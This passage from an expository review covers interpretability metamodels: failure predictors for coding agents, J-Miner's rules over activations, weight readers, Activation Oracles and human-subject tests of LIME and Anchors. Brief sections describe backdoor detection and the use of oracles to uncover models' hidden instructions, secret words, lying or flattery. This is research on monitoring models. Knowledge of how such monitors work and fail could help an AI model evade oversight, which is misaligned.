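This is a good result for a new dataset, but the explanations are weaker than the predictions. Ma and colleagues say that their method captures which concepts occur together with failure, not which cause it. A tumour concept may be weak because the network has misread the image, or because the image is ambiguous even to a person. Some of the most predictive concepts had no recognisable meaning. When the researchers replaced the classifier with a single decision tree, which is easier to read, the F1 score for detecting failures fell from 63.5 to 58.7.

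### A hard issue, a weak model or a bad run

Coding agents can work on a problem for a long time before failing. Developers would like to predict failure partway through a run so that they can stop it, restart it or switch to another model. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (Shi and Assunção, 2026) investigated what such predictors learn. A run can fail because the issue is hard for most models, because this model is weak, or because this attempt went wrong. The same model is likely to succeed on a second try only in the last case.

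The study used 3,492 runs by seven language models on the 500 software issues in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. Each model attempted each issue once, and 994 of the runs failed. The predictors read the agent's reasoning, commands and tool outputs, but were not given the issue's text or the model's name.

AUROC compares every failed run with every successful one. The test runs formed 494,109 such pairs, of which only about 1,700 (0.34%) compared two models on the same issue. A predictor can therefore get a high AUROC by recognising hard issues, even if it learns nothing about what went wrong in a particular run.

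Shi and Assunção scored each issue by the share of 16 other models that had failed it, and each model by its overall failure rate. Neither score uses anything that happened during the run. The table compares these scores with two predictors that use data from the run, for the 2,840 runs still in progress after 20 steps.

| Score | AUROC, all pairs | AUROC, pairs from the same issue |
|---|---|---|
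| Difficulty of the issue | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| Failure rate of the model | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Difficulty and failure rate | 0.93 | 0.72 |
| Predictor, last eight steps | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Predictor, whole run so far | 0.63 | 0.61 |

Issue difficulty alone did far better than either predictor. On pairs from the same issue, the predictors were slightly better than chance, mostly because their scores reflected which models are stronger. When the stronger model failed and the weaker one succeeded, their AUROC was only 0.42, so they tended to favour the wrong run. Adding the predictors' scores to difficulty and failure rate did not measurably improve the AUROC in any of the 18 versions tested.

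The difficulty score is not a practical alternative, because 16 other models must already have attempted the issue. It is a baseline that shows what can produce a high AUROC. The loan model's error tree has the same limitation on a small scale, since its AUROC of 0.74 comes entirely from comparisons between groups.

An alarm from such a predictor is a poor guide to what to do next. Shi and Assunção imagine a model that solves 90% of easy issues and 10% of hard ones, where half of the issues are hard. A score that only indicates whether an issue is hard has an AUROC of 0.90. But a second attempt would fix only 10% of the failed runs it flags, compared with 90% of the failures it misses, which are all on easy issues.

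Second attempts could help if developers knew when to make them. In a separate dataset, two models attempted each of 522 issues at least four times. Issue difficulty accounted for 53% of the variation in outcomes, and differences between runs of the same model on the same issue accounted for 42%. Only 4.6% came from some models being better at particular issues. Using past results to choose a model for each issue raised the success rate on new runs by 0.09 percentage points, compared with always using the better model.

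The main results come from only one benchmark and one scaffold, the repeated runs come from older models, and most of the predictors were simple classifiers based on word counts. A better predictor might find signs of a bad run that these missed. To show this, its developers would have to report AUROC within issues, preferably for repeated runs of the same model.

Other researchers ask a language model, called a judge, to read a failed run and name the step that caused the failure. A high score on this task can be just as misleading. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) examined a benchmark whose designers had inserted one error into each run. In 311 runs of one agent, a simple classifier that read each step separately found the faulty step every time, while the language model GPT-4.1 found it in 58.8% of them. The classifier could not compare a step with the rest of the run,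 so it must have recognised the wording of inserted errors.

The agent's recorded reasoning also stopped after the inserted error in all but one of these runs. Judges trained on the benchmark's answers found at least 99.7% of the faulty steps. When Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning to the later steps without moving the error, these judges' accuracy fell by 31 to 99 percentage points.

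## Metamodels that read a network's weights or activations

A metamodel can also take its input from inside the source model, as Ma and colleagues' failure predictor for tumour scans does. Researchers hope this will show how a model arrives at its outputs, which a surrogate fitted only to those outputs can't establish. Three designs do this in very different ways.

| Design | Input to the metamodel | What researchers get |
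|---|---|---|
| Rule over activations | Word-like readings from one classifier's activations | One rule that predicts the classifier's output for any text |
| Weight reader | The weights of a whole network | A property of the network, a warning of a flaw, or a program |
| Activation reader | Activations from one input, and a question | An answer in words about that input |

### How J-Miner builds its rule

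J-Miner, by Gao and colleagues, uses the first of these designs. Their main source models are copies of a small language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, each fine-tuned (trained further) to answer one yes/no question about a text, such as whether a message is spam. GloVE also writes rules over short phrases for models that judge text, but a separate language model suggests its phrases, whereas J-Miner takes its variables from the classifier's own activations. It works as follows:

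1. At each layer and each position in the text, take the activations h and turn them into a score for every word in the model's vocabulary: scores = U · Norm(J · h). J is the average effect that a small change at this layer has on the final layer, estimated from 1,000 passages of Wikipedia. Norm rescales the result, and U is the table of weights the model itself uses to choose its next word.
2. Keep the three words with the highest scores at each position. A word counts as active for a text if it appears among these three anywhere in the text, in any of the last ten layers.
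3. Discard words that would give the answer away, such as "spam" or "toxic", and words that are active in fewer than 3% of texts.
4. Rank the remaining words by the gap Δ, which is the difference between how often a word is active in texts the classifier labels "yes" and in texts it labels "no".
5. Take the top K words as variables and fit a rule to the classifier's outputs.

The usual rule is a scorecard that predicts "yes" if b + w₁c₁ + … + w_K c_K is above zero, where each c is 1 if its word is active and 0 if not. Gao and colleagues also fitted short logical rules that join at most five conditions with "and" and "or".

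If "yes" and "no" count equally, the best rule using a single variable with gap Δ has a fidelity of 1/2 + Δ/2. In the loan data, 90% of approved applicants and 10% of rejected ones have a high income, so Δ is 0.8 and the best fidelity is 0.9, which the rule "approve if high income" achieves. Debt and customer status each have a Δ of 0.5 and a best fidelity of 0.75.

Ranking variables one at a time ignores overlap between them. If the loan data contained a second, identical income column, it would rank second and add no information. In practice this made little difference to J-Miner, at least for pairs. Its two top-ranked variables matched 81.1% of outputs on average, compared with 82.1% for the best pair found by exhaustive search.

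### How well the rule matches the classifier

The table shows fidelity on texts not used for fitting. The literal-word rules come from the same procedure, but each variable records whether a given word appears in the text.

| Task | Constant guess | 1 variable | 16 variables | 16 literal words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam messages | 50.0% | 95.0% | 98.3% | 92.3% |
| Sentiment | 56.2% | 69.8% | 84.3% | 62.3% |
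| Formality | 51.5% | 83.3% | 95.3% | 78.7% |
| Film reviews | 52.2% | 76.0% | 89.5% | 69.8% |
| Toxic comments | 57.2% | 77.8% | 90.5% | 61.0% |
| Sarcastic headlines | 54.8% | 58.3% | 75.0% | 66.3% |
| **Average** | **53.7%** | **76.7%** | **88.8%** | **71.7%** |

Fidelity varies widely between tasks. One variable is nearly enough for spam, but for sarcasm it hardly beats a constant guess, and even 64 variables reach only 82.8%. On HateXplain, a harder task with more than two labels, the 16-variable rule matched 66.0% of outputs and the literal words matched 65.3%, so reading the activations gained almost nothing there. The results carried over to other models. Across six language models from four families and four of the tasks, fidelity ranged from 77.3% to 95.3%, and J-Miner beat the literal words every time.

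J-Miner's rules match the classifier's output on only 66.2% of its 281 mistakes (50.9% for literal words), compared with 90.0% of the other 3,019 test texts, a figure inferred from the task figures. Someone who used the rules to study the classifier's mistakes would therefore mispredict its output on about a third of them.

Gao and colleagues also refitted the rules to the dataset's labels instead of the classifier's outputs, keeping the same variables. The refitted rules still matched the classifier on 63.7% of its mistakes. Fitting the weights to the classifier's outputs therefore accounts for little of J-Miner's advantage over literal words, and most of the advantage seems to come from the variables. When the classifier misreads a text, its activations probably reflect the misreading, so any rule that uses them will tend to repeat the mistake.

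### What the variables mean

The words in J-Miner's rules are names for internal readings. When a variable is active, its name appears in the text only 9.8% of the time on average. In one toxic comment, "hate" was active at the words "dark" and "shameless". In a short negative review of a *Twilight* film, "amazing" was active at "soooo" and counted towards a positive verdict, but "bad" and "worse" outweighed it. When Gao and colleagues ignored every activation whose name was in the text and refitted the rules, average fidelity fell only from 88.8% to 88.6%.

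A reader who takes "hate" to mean that the comment mentions hatred will therefore usually be wrong. An inactive variable is also easy to misread. It means only that the word never reached the top three, not that the text expresses the opposite.

More faithful readings were harder to understand. J-Miner's variables averaged 89.9% fidelity across four tasks, and 63 of their 64 names were complete English words. Leaving out J raised fidelity to 90.8%, but only 24 names were English words, and the rest were fragments or characters from other scripts. Features from sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to break activations into many separate parts, reached 91.7% but had no names.

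These readings might merely restate a verdict the classifier has already reached. Removing the label words only partly addresses this, because synonyms remain. Results from the earliest layer that J-Miner uses are better evidence against it. For sentiment, film reviews and toxic comments, rules built from that layer alone had a fidelity of 83% to 89%, while verdicts read from the same layer at the classifier's answer position matched the final output only 55% to 60% of the time. The rules thus use information that is present before the answer is readable at that position, although a partial verdict could already exist elsewhere in the text.

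Gao and colleagues tested whether the readings matter to the classifier. They took the variable with the largest effect on each rule's score, deleted the words where it was active, and checked whether the classifier's own score moved in the direction the rule predicted. It did in about 61% of cases on average, compared with 48% when they deleted the same number of words at random. The difference was present on all six tasks, so the readings tend to point to words that matter. But 61% is modest, and deleting a word can alter several variables at once, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of any one of them.

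A final experiment shows why fidelity to outputs doesn't prove that a rule describes the internals correctly, even when the rule is built from activations. Gao and colleagues trained a small separate model to predict the 16 variables from the text, so that the rule could run without the classifier. The small model predicted all 16 correctly for only 18.4% of texts, yet the rule's fidelity rose from 88.8% to 91.1%. When they also trained the small model to imitate the classifier's verdicts, fidelity rose to 93.3% while the predicted variables became less accurate. Fidelity rose because most of the small model's errors moved the rule's score towards the classifier's verdict.

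### Learning to read weights

J-Miner describes one classifier at a time. A weight reader is a metamodel that researchers train on many networks so that it can describe a network outside its training set. Each training example pairs a network's weights with a fact about that network. The fact can be a property of the network's training (such as the dataset or the learning algorithm), a flaw that the researchers planted, or the program that the network runs.

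Lauro Langosco and colleagues used this design in 2023 to detect backdoors, planted flaws that make a network give an attacker's chosen output whenever a certain pattern appears in the input. They trained a metamodel on about 4,000 small image classifiers, some clean and some with backdoors. It correctly identified more than 99% of new networks when their trigger patterns were of the same kind as in training, but had only partial success with other kinds.

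Recovering a program is more ambitious, because the program would be a complete account of the network that people can run and check. Researchers create training examples with Tracr, a compiler that turns short programs in a language called RASP into the weights of a transformer. They can generate and compile programs automatically, then train a decompiler, a metamodel that predicts the program from the weights. In 2024, Hannes Thurnherr and Kaspar Riesen reported that their decompiler reproduced the exact program for more than 30% of test networks, and that more than 70% of its programs behaved identically to the originals.

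These results are weak evidence about ordinary networks. Tracr stores each variable of a program in its own part of the activations and leaves most weights at zero, whereas training usually spreads a variable over many weights and uses the same weights for many variables. Researchers also know a Tracr network's program in advance only because somebody wrote it. An ordinary language model may have no short program to recover, and if a decompiler produced one, researchers would have no original to compare it with. They could still run the program and measure its fidelity to the model, as with any other surrogate.

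Even in a simple network, many different sets of weights can produce the same decisions. Suppose a network computes the loan rule with two internal units, counting each feature as 1 if true and 0 if not. One unit switches on if "high income" plus "low debt" exceeds 1.5, and the other if "existing customer" minus "high income" exceeds 0.5. The network approves if either unit is on. Swapping the units changes the order of the weights but no decisions. Multiplying one unit's weights and threshold by ten doesn't change any decisions either. With 100 units, there are more than 10¹⁵⁷ possible orders. A metamodel that reads weights has to learn that all these versions of a network are equivalent.

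Compute also limits metamodels that read weights. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) chose to study activations in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* because every example of weights requires training a network. Researchers can train thousands of small image classifiers as examples for a weight reader, but not thousands of large language models.

A detector trained on planted flaws may learn the traces of a particular method of planting, which would explain its weaker results on unfamiliar triggers. Real flaws are also likely to be much rarer than planted ones are in the training set. If one network in 1,000 had a backdoor and the detector classified 99% of both clean and backdoored networks correctly, it would raise about ten false alarms for every backdoor it found.

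### Can a general language model read weights?

A language model might be able to read a network's weights without special training. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) describes a report by Takehi and colleagues that GPT-6 Astra could name the game a small network had learned to play by reading the network's weights. The prompt told GPT-6 Astra what each of the network's inputs represented.

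Ahmed gave Claude Opus 5.5 less help. The source models were image classifiers with about 125,000 weights, and each prompt contained all of the weights as text but no class names. Claude could not run code or the network itself. Several of its answers were:

| Network trained on | Claude's answer |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, a well-known set of small photographs | CIFAR-10, with 90% and 92% confidence for two networks |
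| CIFAR-10, with the outputs reordered | CIFAR-10, with 72% confidence |
| CIFAR-10, with the weights scrambled | CIFAR-10 as a best guess, with 45% confidence |
| Photographs of fast food (three networks) | CIFAR-10 |
| Japanese characters | MNIST, a well-known set of handwritten digits |
| Satellite images | Animal photographs from CIFAR-10 |

Claude's correct answers are weak evidence that it understood the weights, because it also named CIFAR-10 for the scrambled network, which did no better than guessing, and for networks that had never been trained on CIFAR-10.

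The reordered network is the most informative case. Four of its ten outputs are vehicles and six are animals, and the weights of the last layer separate the two groups. After Ahmed moved the vehicles from their standard positions, Claude still found the two groups correctly. But it named the classes from its memory of the standard order, so all its interpretations of pairs of classes were wrong.

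Claude also did some calculations well. When Ahmed stopped training a network after three steps, Claude inferred from the weights that it had been trained for about three. Ahmed concludes that Claude combined local arithmetic with familiarity with public datasets, and found no sign that it traced the network's calculation from input to output. Ahmed ran most of these conditions only once, with one language model, so the results don't establish what such models can do. They suggest that tests of a weight reader should include scrambled weights and unfamiliar data.

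Fine-tuning language models to read raw weights may give better results. Ahmed cites Weight Oracles, which are trained this way and pass part of the calculation to ordinary code. Their developers report that the models simulate small transformers with up to 99% accuracy on unseen cases. This result is also for small networks, and simulating a network is a different task from explaining it.

### Language models that answer questions about activations

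An activation reader is a language model that receives another model's activations and a question in plain words. Earlier tools called probes are simple classifiers that each detect one property in activations, such as whether a statement is true, so researchers must train a new probe for each property. An activation reader should be able to answer questions that nobody trained it on.

In *Meta-Models*, Costarelli, Allen and Field (2024) tested this idea with yes/no questions. Their source model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and their reader was phi-2, a smaller model from another company. They used example conversations to make Llama behave in a certain way, such as giving negative opinions of films, and recorded its activations. They then replaced placeholders in phi-2's prompt with these activations. They trained phi-2 on questions about sentiment, emotion and language, then tested whether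 it could tell when Llama was lying.

After training on sentiment alone, the reader was right about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding the emotion and language questions reduced this to about 50%. Each result is an average of only two runs, and the researchers compared many combinations of training data, so the best figures are probably partly due to luck. Costarelli and colleagues claim that their reader handles new tasks better than probes do, but they report no figures for probes.

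### Activation Oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained readers on far more varied data. An Activation Oracle is a copy of the source model that researchers fine-tune to answer questions about activations. As in the earlier design, the question contains placeholders. If v is an activation from the source model and h is the oracle's own activation at a placeholder, the oracle continues its calculation with

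h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

where ‖h‖ is the length of h. The scaling gives the added part the same length as h, so that activations from different layers have a similar influence.

The training set had about a million examples of three kinds:

- Questions about hidden instructions. The source model has been told to behave in some way, such as talking like a pirate, and the oracle might have to describe its tone.
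- Yes/no questions adapted from seven existing classification datasets, such as whether a review is positive.
- Predicting up to 20 tokens (words or parts of words) that come before or after the passage from which the activations were taken. This needs no human labels, so researchers can make as many examples as they like.

The main tests used copies of the source model that had been fine-tuned to hold secrets, while the oracle had been trained only on the original model's activations. In one test, 20 models had each been trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best previous method that looks inside the model. In another, the model followed an encoded instruction that it was trained not to reveal. The oracle identified the instruction in 59% of cases, compared with 52% for the best previous internal method.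 In a third, the secret was the user's gender, and the oracle also did better than the earlier internal methods.

The best method that used only a model's text was to make it complete a sentence beginning "The secret is". The oracle, which reads the model's internals, did at least as well on two of the three secrets but worse on the third.

A fourth test used models that had learned to give bad advice in one area, such as finance. The oracle received the difference between a model's activations before and after this training. Another language model then used the oracle's answer to work out what the training was about. The average score was 2 out of 5, which corresponds to naming the right area. An existing method scored the same but, unlike the oracle, needed tuning for each task.

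Karvonen and colleagues also trained models on the tastes of 100 fictional people and asked the oracle about those tastes when the prompt contained only a person's name. For the three openly available models, accuracy rose from about 5% without oracle training to about 14% with the full training. For Claude Haiku 3.5, it was 35%. The trained models themselves answered more than 80% of open questions about these people correctly, so the oracles recovered only a small part of what the models could state. The oracles were not trained to express doubt and often gave wrong answers when they had little evidence.

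### The answer may come from the reconstructed text

An activation reader can give correct answers without learning anything about how the source model processes its input. Activations contain much of the text that produced them, so a reader could reconstruct that text and answer from it, as any language model could if given the text. Researchers call this text inversion. One of the three kinds of training for Activation Oracles, predicting neighbouring words, directly rewards reconstructing text.

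Suppose a classifier labels a sarcastic film review positive. A reader asked whether the classifier treats the review as positive will wrongly answer "no" if it reconstructs the review and recognises the sarcasm, because it is judging the review instead of the classifier. Its answers would still be right for every review the classifier labels correctly, so a high overall score could hide the problem. Tests should therefore include cases the source model gets wrong, like the 281 texts for J-Miner.

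The tests with planted secrets are stronger evidence, because the answer isn't in the text. A prompt that contains only a fictional person's name doesn't reveal their favourite food, and the oracle was made from the original model, which never learned it. An oracle that beats guessing must have found information about the food in the activations. The encoded instruction is weaker evidence, because the source model receives it in its prompt, and an oracle that reconstructed the prompt might be able to decode it.

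Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, compared an oracle with a model trained on the same questions but given the preceding text instead of the activations. The text-based model performed about as well. They ran this comparison only once, early in the project, and say they are too unsure of the result to present it as strong evidence. If the result held on every task, an oracle would have no advantage over reading the text when monitoring a model, though it could still show whether a particular activation contains some piece of information.

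### The 2026 revision

Bauer and colleagues changed the training in four ways to try to reduce three complaints about the first oracles: text inversion, invented details, and answers too vague to be wrong.

The most important change was a new set of questions. A language model split the source model's written reasoning in two and wrote a question about the second part. The question was meant to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but possible from its activations. For example, the activations might show what the source model is about to do before it has written about it. The researchers also trained the oracle on the source model's own writing instead of web pages, gave it activations from five neighbouring layers instead of one, and doubled the strength with which they added the activations.

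Bauer and colleagues scored the result on AObench, a set of 11 tests they designed for the purpose. The original training method scored 0.244 on a scale adjusted so that guessing scores zero. The new questions alone raised this to 0.310, and all four changes together raised it to 0.435. The score for giving specific answers rose from 0.076 to 0.205, which is still low. The new questions made invented details more common, probably because the oracle was making more specific claims, but the other changes then reduced them. Bauer and colleagues call the gains in capability marginal and the gains in usability substantial.

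One AObench test deals with text inversion especially well. The researchers take the same words from two contexts, give the oracle the activations from each, and check whether its answers differ meaningfully. An oracle that recovered only those words would give the same answer twice. However, activations can carry traces of the earlier text, so a difference doesn't prove that the oracle has understood the source model's reasoning.

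When asked whether a model was flattering the user, the original oracle was right only 50% of the time because it nearly always answered "no". It still generally assigned "yes" a higher probability when "yes" was correct, giving an AUROC of 0.83. Researchers can also check the oracle's answers by repeating the question. In the secret-word test with activations from a single position, one answer was right 46.6% of the time. When the researchers asked ten times and accepted an answer only if at least eight responses agreed, 94.3% of accepted answers were right, but they rejected about 80% of the cases.

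For narrow questions, a probe may be enough. Bauer and colleagues trained oracles on specific tasks about a model's reasoning. The oracles consistently matched simple linear probes but never clearly beat them. Bauer and colleagues recommend oracles for open questions, such as why a model has just abandoned a line of thought. But a user can often learn the same thing by reading the model's written reasoning.

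### From one input to a whole dataset

An activation reader is trained on a million examples but usually explains the activations of a single input, which makes its explanation local. J-Miner's rule applies to every text, and researchers can measure its fidelity over a dataset. The test on bad advice comes closer to a global claim because it is designed to identify what training changed in a model, but its evidence still comes from particular prompts.

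To make a claim about a whole dataset, a researcher has to choose a sample of inputs, ask the metamodel the same question about each and combine the answers. Errors in the individual answers can distort the combined result. Suppose a bank uses a language model to assess application letters, and the model relies on the applicant's debt in 100 of 1,000 decisions. If the metamodel answers "yes, it relied on debt" for 80% of those 100 decisions and 10% of the other 900, it gives 80 + 90 = 170 positive answers. The bank would conclude that debt mattered in 17% of decisions instead of 10%, and more than half of the positive answers would be wrong.

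If the bank knew the two error rates, it could correct the total:

true share = (0.17 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.10

Measuring the reader's error rates would require cases where it is already known whether the model relied on debt. Researchers can create such cases by planting the behaviour in a copy of the model, but the reader's error rates on the copy may differ from those on the original. The rates may also differ between groups of applicants, in which case one correction for the whole dataset would be wrong for each group. Asking an oracle to justify an answer doesn't help much, because the oracle is itself a large language model and, as Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge, gives answers without revealing the steps behind them.

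### A generative model of activations

Luo and colleagues also use the word "meta-model", but for something that doesn't produce explanations. They trained a generative model on one billion activations from a language model, so that it could produce new activations that closely resemble real ones. Their method, diffusion, is also common in image generators. In training, a program mixes a real activation z with random noise ε:

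z_t = (1 − t) · z + t · ε

where t runs from 0 (no noise) to 1 (only noise). The generative model learns to undo the mixing. Afterwards it can start from pure noise and arrive at a realistic activation in small steps.

In the loan example, this would be like knowing how many applicants of each kind there are but not which of them f approves. Similarly, Bastani and colleagues' mixture of bell curves supplied realistic inputs, but the explanation came from the tree.

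Luo and colleagues use their generative model in two ways. The first is to improve steering, in which researchers add a fixed list of numbers to a language model's activations to push its output towards some topic or attitude. Strong steering tends to garble the text. To reduce this, Luo and colleagues add noise to the altered activations and have the generative model remove it. This makes the activations more realistic and the text more fluent for the same amount of steering.

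The generative model's other use is as a source of variables. It is a neural network, and some of its internal units respond to recognisable concepts, such as baseball. Over 113 yes/no tasks on Llama-8B, the best single unit for each task had an average AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.82 for the best single neuron in the language model itself. But researchers needed labelled examples to match units to concepts. To explain the language model's decisions with these units, they would still have to fit a rule that connects the units to the language model's outputs, as J-Miner does with its words.

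## Tests of what people learn from each kind of explanation

An explanation can match the source model closely and still teach its readers nothing, because they have to understand it and apply it to new cases. In 2017, Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim proposed measuring this by asking people to predict a model's outputs. A model is "simulatable" if people can do so. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, describe two versions of the test:

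- In forward simulation, people learn from explanations of some cases and then predict the model's output for new ones.
- In counterfactual simulation, people see a case, the model's output and an explanation of it, and then predict the output for an altered copy of the case.

Other researchers have asked people to find a fault in a model, to choose the better of two models, or to edit an input until the output changes. These tests measure what people can do after seeing an explanation, not whether they like it or feel that they understand the model.

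A person's score depends on both the explanation's fidelity and how accurately they read it. Someone who follows the two-leaf loan tree without mistakes will predict f correctly for 90% of applicants, but someone who misreads it for a random tenth of applicants will score 82%.

The design of a test can also favour one kind of explanation. Suppose people taking a counterfactual test must predict what f would do if applicant A had high debt, had a low income or became a customer. LIME's formula for A (with the halving weights) gives the right output for all three changes. The anchor "high income and low debt" gives an answer only for the last, because A no longer satisfies it after either of the other changes. LIME would score higher on this test even though its weight for customer status is misleading, so people can predict outputs correctly and still have learned a wrong reason.

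### Finding faults and choosing between models

Ribeiro and colleagues ran three tests of LIME with human participants in 2016. The first used two versions of their newsgroup classifier. The original relied on words from message headers, and the second was trained after they had removed many of the misleading words by hand. The original was more accurate on newsgroup posts (94.0% against 88.6%) but less accurate on 1,638 web pages about Christianity and atheism (57.3% against 69.0%), so anyone who relied on the usual test accuracy would have picked the worse classifier.

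The participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. They knew the basics of religion but were not experts in machine learning. Each worker saw both classifiers' explanations of six documents, with six words per explanation, and chose the classifier they thought would do better in the real world. The explanations came either from LIME or from a simpler method that removes influential words one at a time, and the documents were chosen either at random or by the SP procedure, which made four settings with 100 workers each. Workers did well in all four, and best with LIME and SP.

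Every group saw explanations with the documents, so the test compares ways of explaining but doesn't measure how much explanations help. But Ribeiro and colleagues mention an earlier study in which people looked at many mistakes on the same newsgroup data without noticing its problems. This is indirect evidence that the explanations helped.

In the second test, other workers tried to repair the worse classifier. Ten people each saw ten explained posts and marked words that the classifier should ignore. The researchers retrained it once for each person, showed each of the ten new classifiers to five more people, and repeated this once more to get 250 classifiers. Accuracy on the web pages improved, and improved more when SP had chosen the posts. Each round took a worker 3.6 minutes on average, so three rounds took just under 11.

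The workers succeeded because they could see that a word like "Posting" has nothing to do with religion. A loan officer who saw weights for income, debt and customer status would have no such clue, since all three are plausible reasons for a decision. These two results therefore apply best to faults that look wrong to an ordinary reader.

For the third test, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. Every wolf in its 20 training photographs stood in snow, so the classifier learned to detect snow. Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a machine learning course saw ten of its predictions, including one husky in snow labelled "wolf" and one wolf without snow labelled "husky". Before seeing explanations, 10 of the 27 trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow or the background as something it might be using. After seeing LIME's explanations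 of the same photographs, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned the background.

This is good evidence that a few local explanations can reveal a fault in the whole model. But the students answered the same questions about the same photographs twice, and no group did so without seeing explanations the second time, so some might have noticed the snow anyway. The ten photographs also included both kinds of exception, which people checking a real model would have to find for themselves.

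### Predicting outputs from LIME and Anchors

Ribeiro and colleagues introduced Anchors in 2018 with a user study that compared it with LIME. They recruited 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course. The students predicted a model's outputs for ten new cases before seeing any explanations, ten more after seeing one, and ten more after seeing two. The models predicted income and reoffending. In a further task, students predicted how a system would answer questions about an image.

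The researchers told students to make a prediction only if they were very confident, and otherwise to choose "I don't know". In the table, "precision" is the share of the students' predictions that were right, and "answered" is the share of cases where they made a prediction. The last two columns give the product of these figures, which estimates the share of all cases that students predicted correctly.

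| Task and explanations seen | Precision, LIME | Precision, Anchors | Answered, LIME | Answered, Anchors | Right among all cases, LIME | Right among all cases, Anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, one | 68.3% | 100.0% | 89.2% | 43.1% | 61% | 43% |
| Income, two | 89.9% | 87.4% | 78.5% | 62.3% | 71% | 54% |
| Reoffending, one | 98.1% | 97.8% | 55.4% | 24.6% | 54% | 24% |
| Reoffending, two | 72.9% | 95.8% | 63.1% | 45.4% | 46% | 43% |
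| First image, one | 57.5% | 93.0% | 71.5% | 31.9% | 41% | 30% |
| Second image, one | 76.3% | 98.9% | 54.2% | 27.3% | 41% | 27% |

Ribeiro and colleagues concluded that anchors give people a more precise understanding with less effort. Students with anchors were seldom wrong, and they were faster on every task. With one explanation of the income model, they took 13 seconds per prediction, while students with LIME took 28.5 seconds. For the first image, LIME's explanation lowered precision from 61.5% with no explanation to 57.5%.

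However, students with anchors made far fewer predictions. By the estimate in the last two columns, they predicted fewer cases correctly than students with LIME in all six comparisons. If students had guessed at random whenever they chose "I don't know", each method would have led to more correct predictions than the other in two of the four comparisons for income and reoffending. So the study supports Anchors for people who need to avoid false beliefs about a model, but not for people who have to predict its output for everyone.

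In the loan model example, someone who knows only applicant A's anchor can predict f for 450 applicants and will be right about all of them. Someone who knows only the two-leaf tree can predict f for all 1,000 and will be right about 900. Which explanation scores higher therefore depends on whether the test measures precision or counts correct predictions.

Hase and Bansal criticised this design in 2020 for favouring very specific explanations, and required a prediction for every case in their own study. They also used equal numbers of cases that the source model got right and wrong. Otherwise, people can do well by working out the true answer without learning anything about the model. For example, if f is right about 920 of the 1,000 loan applicants, a loan officer who could always tell who would repay would predict f's output correctly 92% of the time. In a balanced test, the same officer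 would score 50%.

The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. The source models were small neural networks. One judged film reviews, and the other predicted whether a person earns over $50,000. In the forward test, students studied 16 examples and predicted the model's outputs for new cases. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted the outputs for the same new cases again. The counterfactual test also had one round without explanations and one with them.

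Hase and Bansal tested three kinds of explanation besides LIME and Anchors. The prototype method uses a separate network that classifies a case by its similarity to stored examples, and shows the closest one. The decision boundary method shows a series of small edits that changes the output. The third combines these two with LIME and Anchors. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points. The first two columns pool both tests, and the last two pool both datasets. Average accuracy without explanations was 62.7% for film reviews and 70.7% for income.

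| Explanation | Film reviews | Income | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchors | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| All combined | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Of these changes, only LIME's on the income data (p = 0.014) and the prototype method's in the counterfactual test (p = 0.032) are statistically significant. Even these two are uncertain. The students completed 39 tests across ten combinations of method and dataset, or about four per combination, and most margins of error were between 8 and 11 points. If no explanation had any effect, ten independent comparisons would still have about a 40% chance of producing at least one result with p below 0.05. No group repeated the tests without explanations, so part of any gain may also come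 from practice.

The study is therefore weak evidence that LIME helps people more than Anchors does, and better evidence that neither method has a large, dependable effect. In one example, the anchor for a positive film review was the single word "bittersweet", which the altered review replaced with "teary". The anchor no longer applied, so it didn't help students predict the new output. After students had seen explanations, only 7 of 13 responses to this case were right, and no method improved on the first round.

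### Reading trees, rule lists and weights

Bastani and colleagues tested global explanations with 46 graduate students who had a background in machine learning. Each student answered five questions about a 31-node tree extracted from a random forest that predicted diabetes risk, and five matching questions about a rule list for the same forest. They also answered three questions about a 15-node tree for the pole-balancing program and three about a decision set.

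Students did at least as well with the trees in both cases, although the trees were larger. The difference was significant for the diabetes model (p = 0.02) but not for the pole-balancing program. Students had the most trouble with the rule list when a question depended on the order of the rules. One question required them to see that only the first three lines mattered for patients taking arthritis medication, and 65% answered it correctly, compared with 91% for the corresponding question about the tree.

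These questions test whether people can read the explanation, not whether they can predict the source model. A typical question is whether certain patients are at high risk "according to the decision tree". A student could answer every question correctly and still be wrong about the forest, so Bastani and colleagues also compared the correct answers with the forest's behaviour. On the four diabetes questions they could check, all of the tree's answers and three of the rule list's answers agreed with the forest. All of the pole-balancing answers agreed with the program.

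One question was which patients a hospital should help to stop smoking if it wants to reduce diabetes risk. The correct answer was the patients for whom smoking changes the tree's output. But this doesn't show that quitting would reduce their risk more than other patients', and the same forest had learned at least one pattern that a physician thought was not causal. People who read a metamodel well may trust it too much as evidence about the world.

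This study tested no local explanations and had no group without explanations. It can help a researcher choose between a tree and a rule list, but not between a tree and LIME.

*Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) compared two kinds of global metamodel in a much larger study, with 27,600 responses from 340 participants. The source models were small neural networks that used only six features to classify wines by quality and mushrooms as edible or poisonous. Participants saw a decision tree, the weights of a linear model, or both. They predicted the network's outputs and, in a counterfactual task, tried to change the output by changing one feature.

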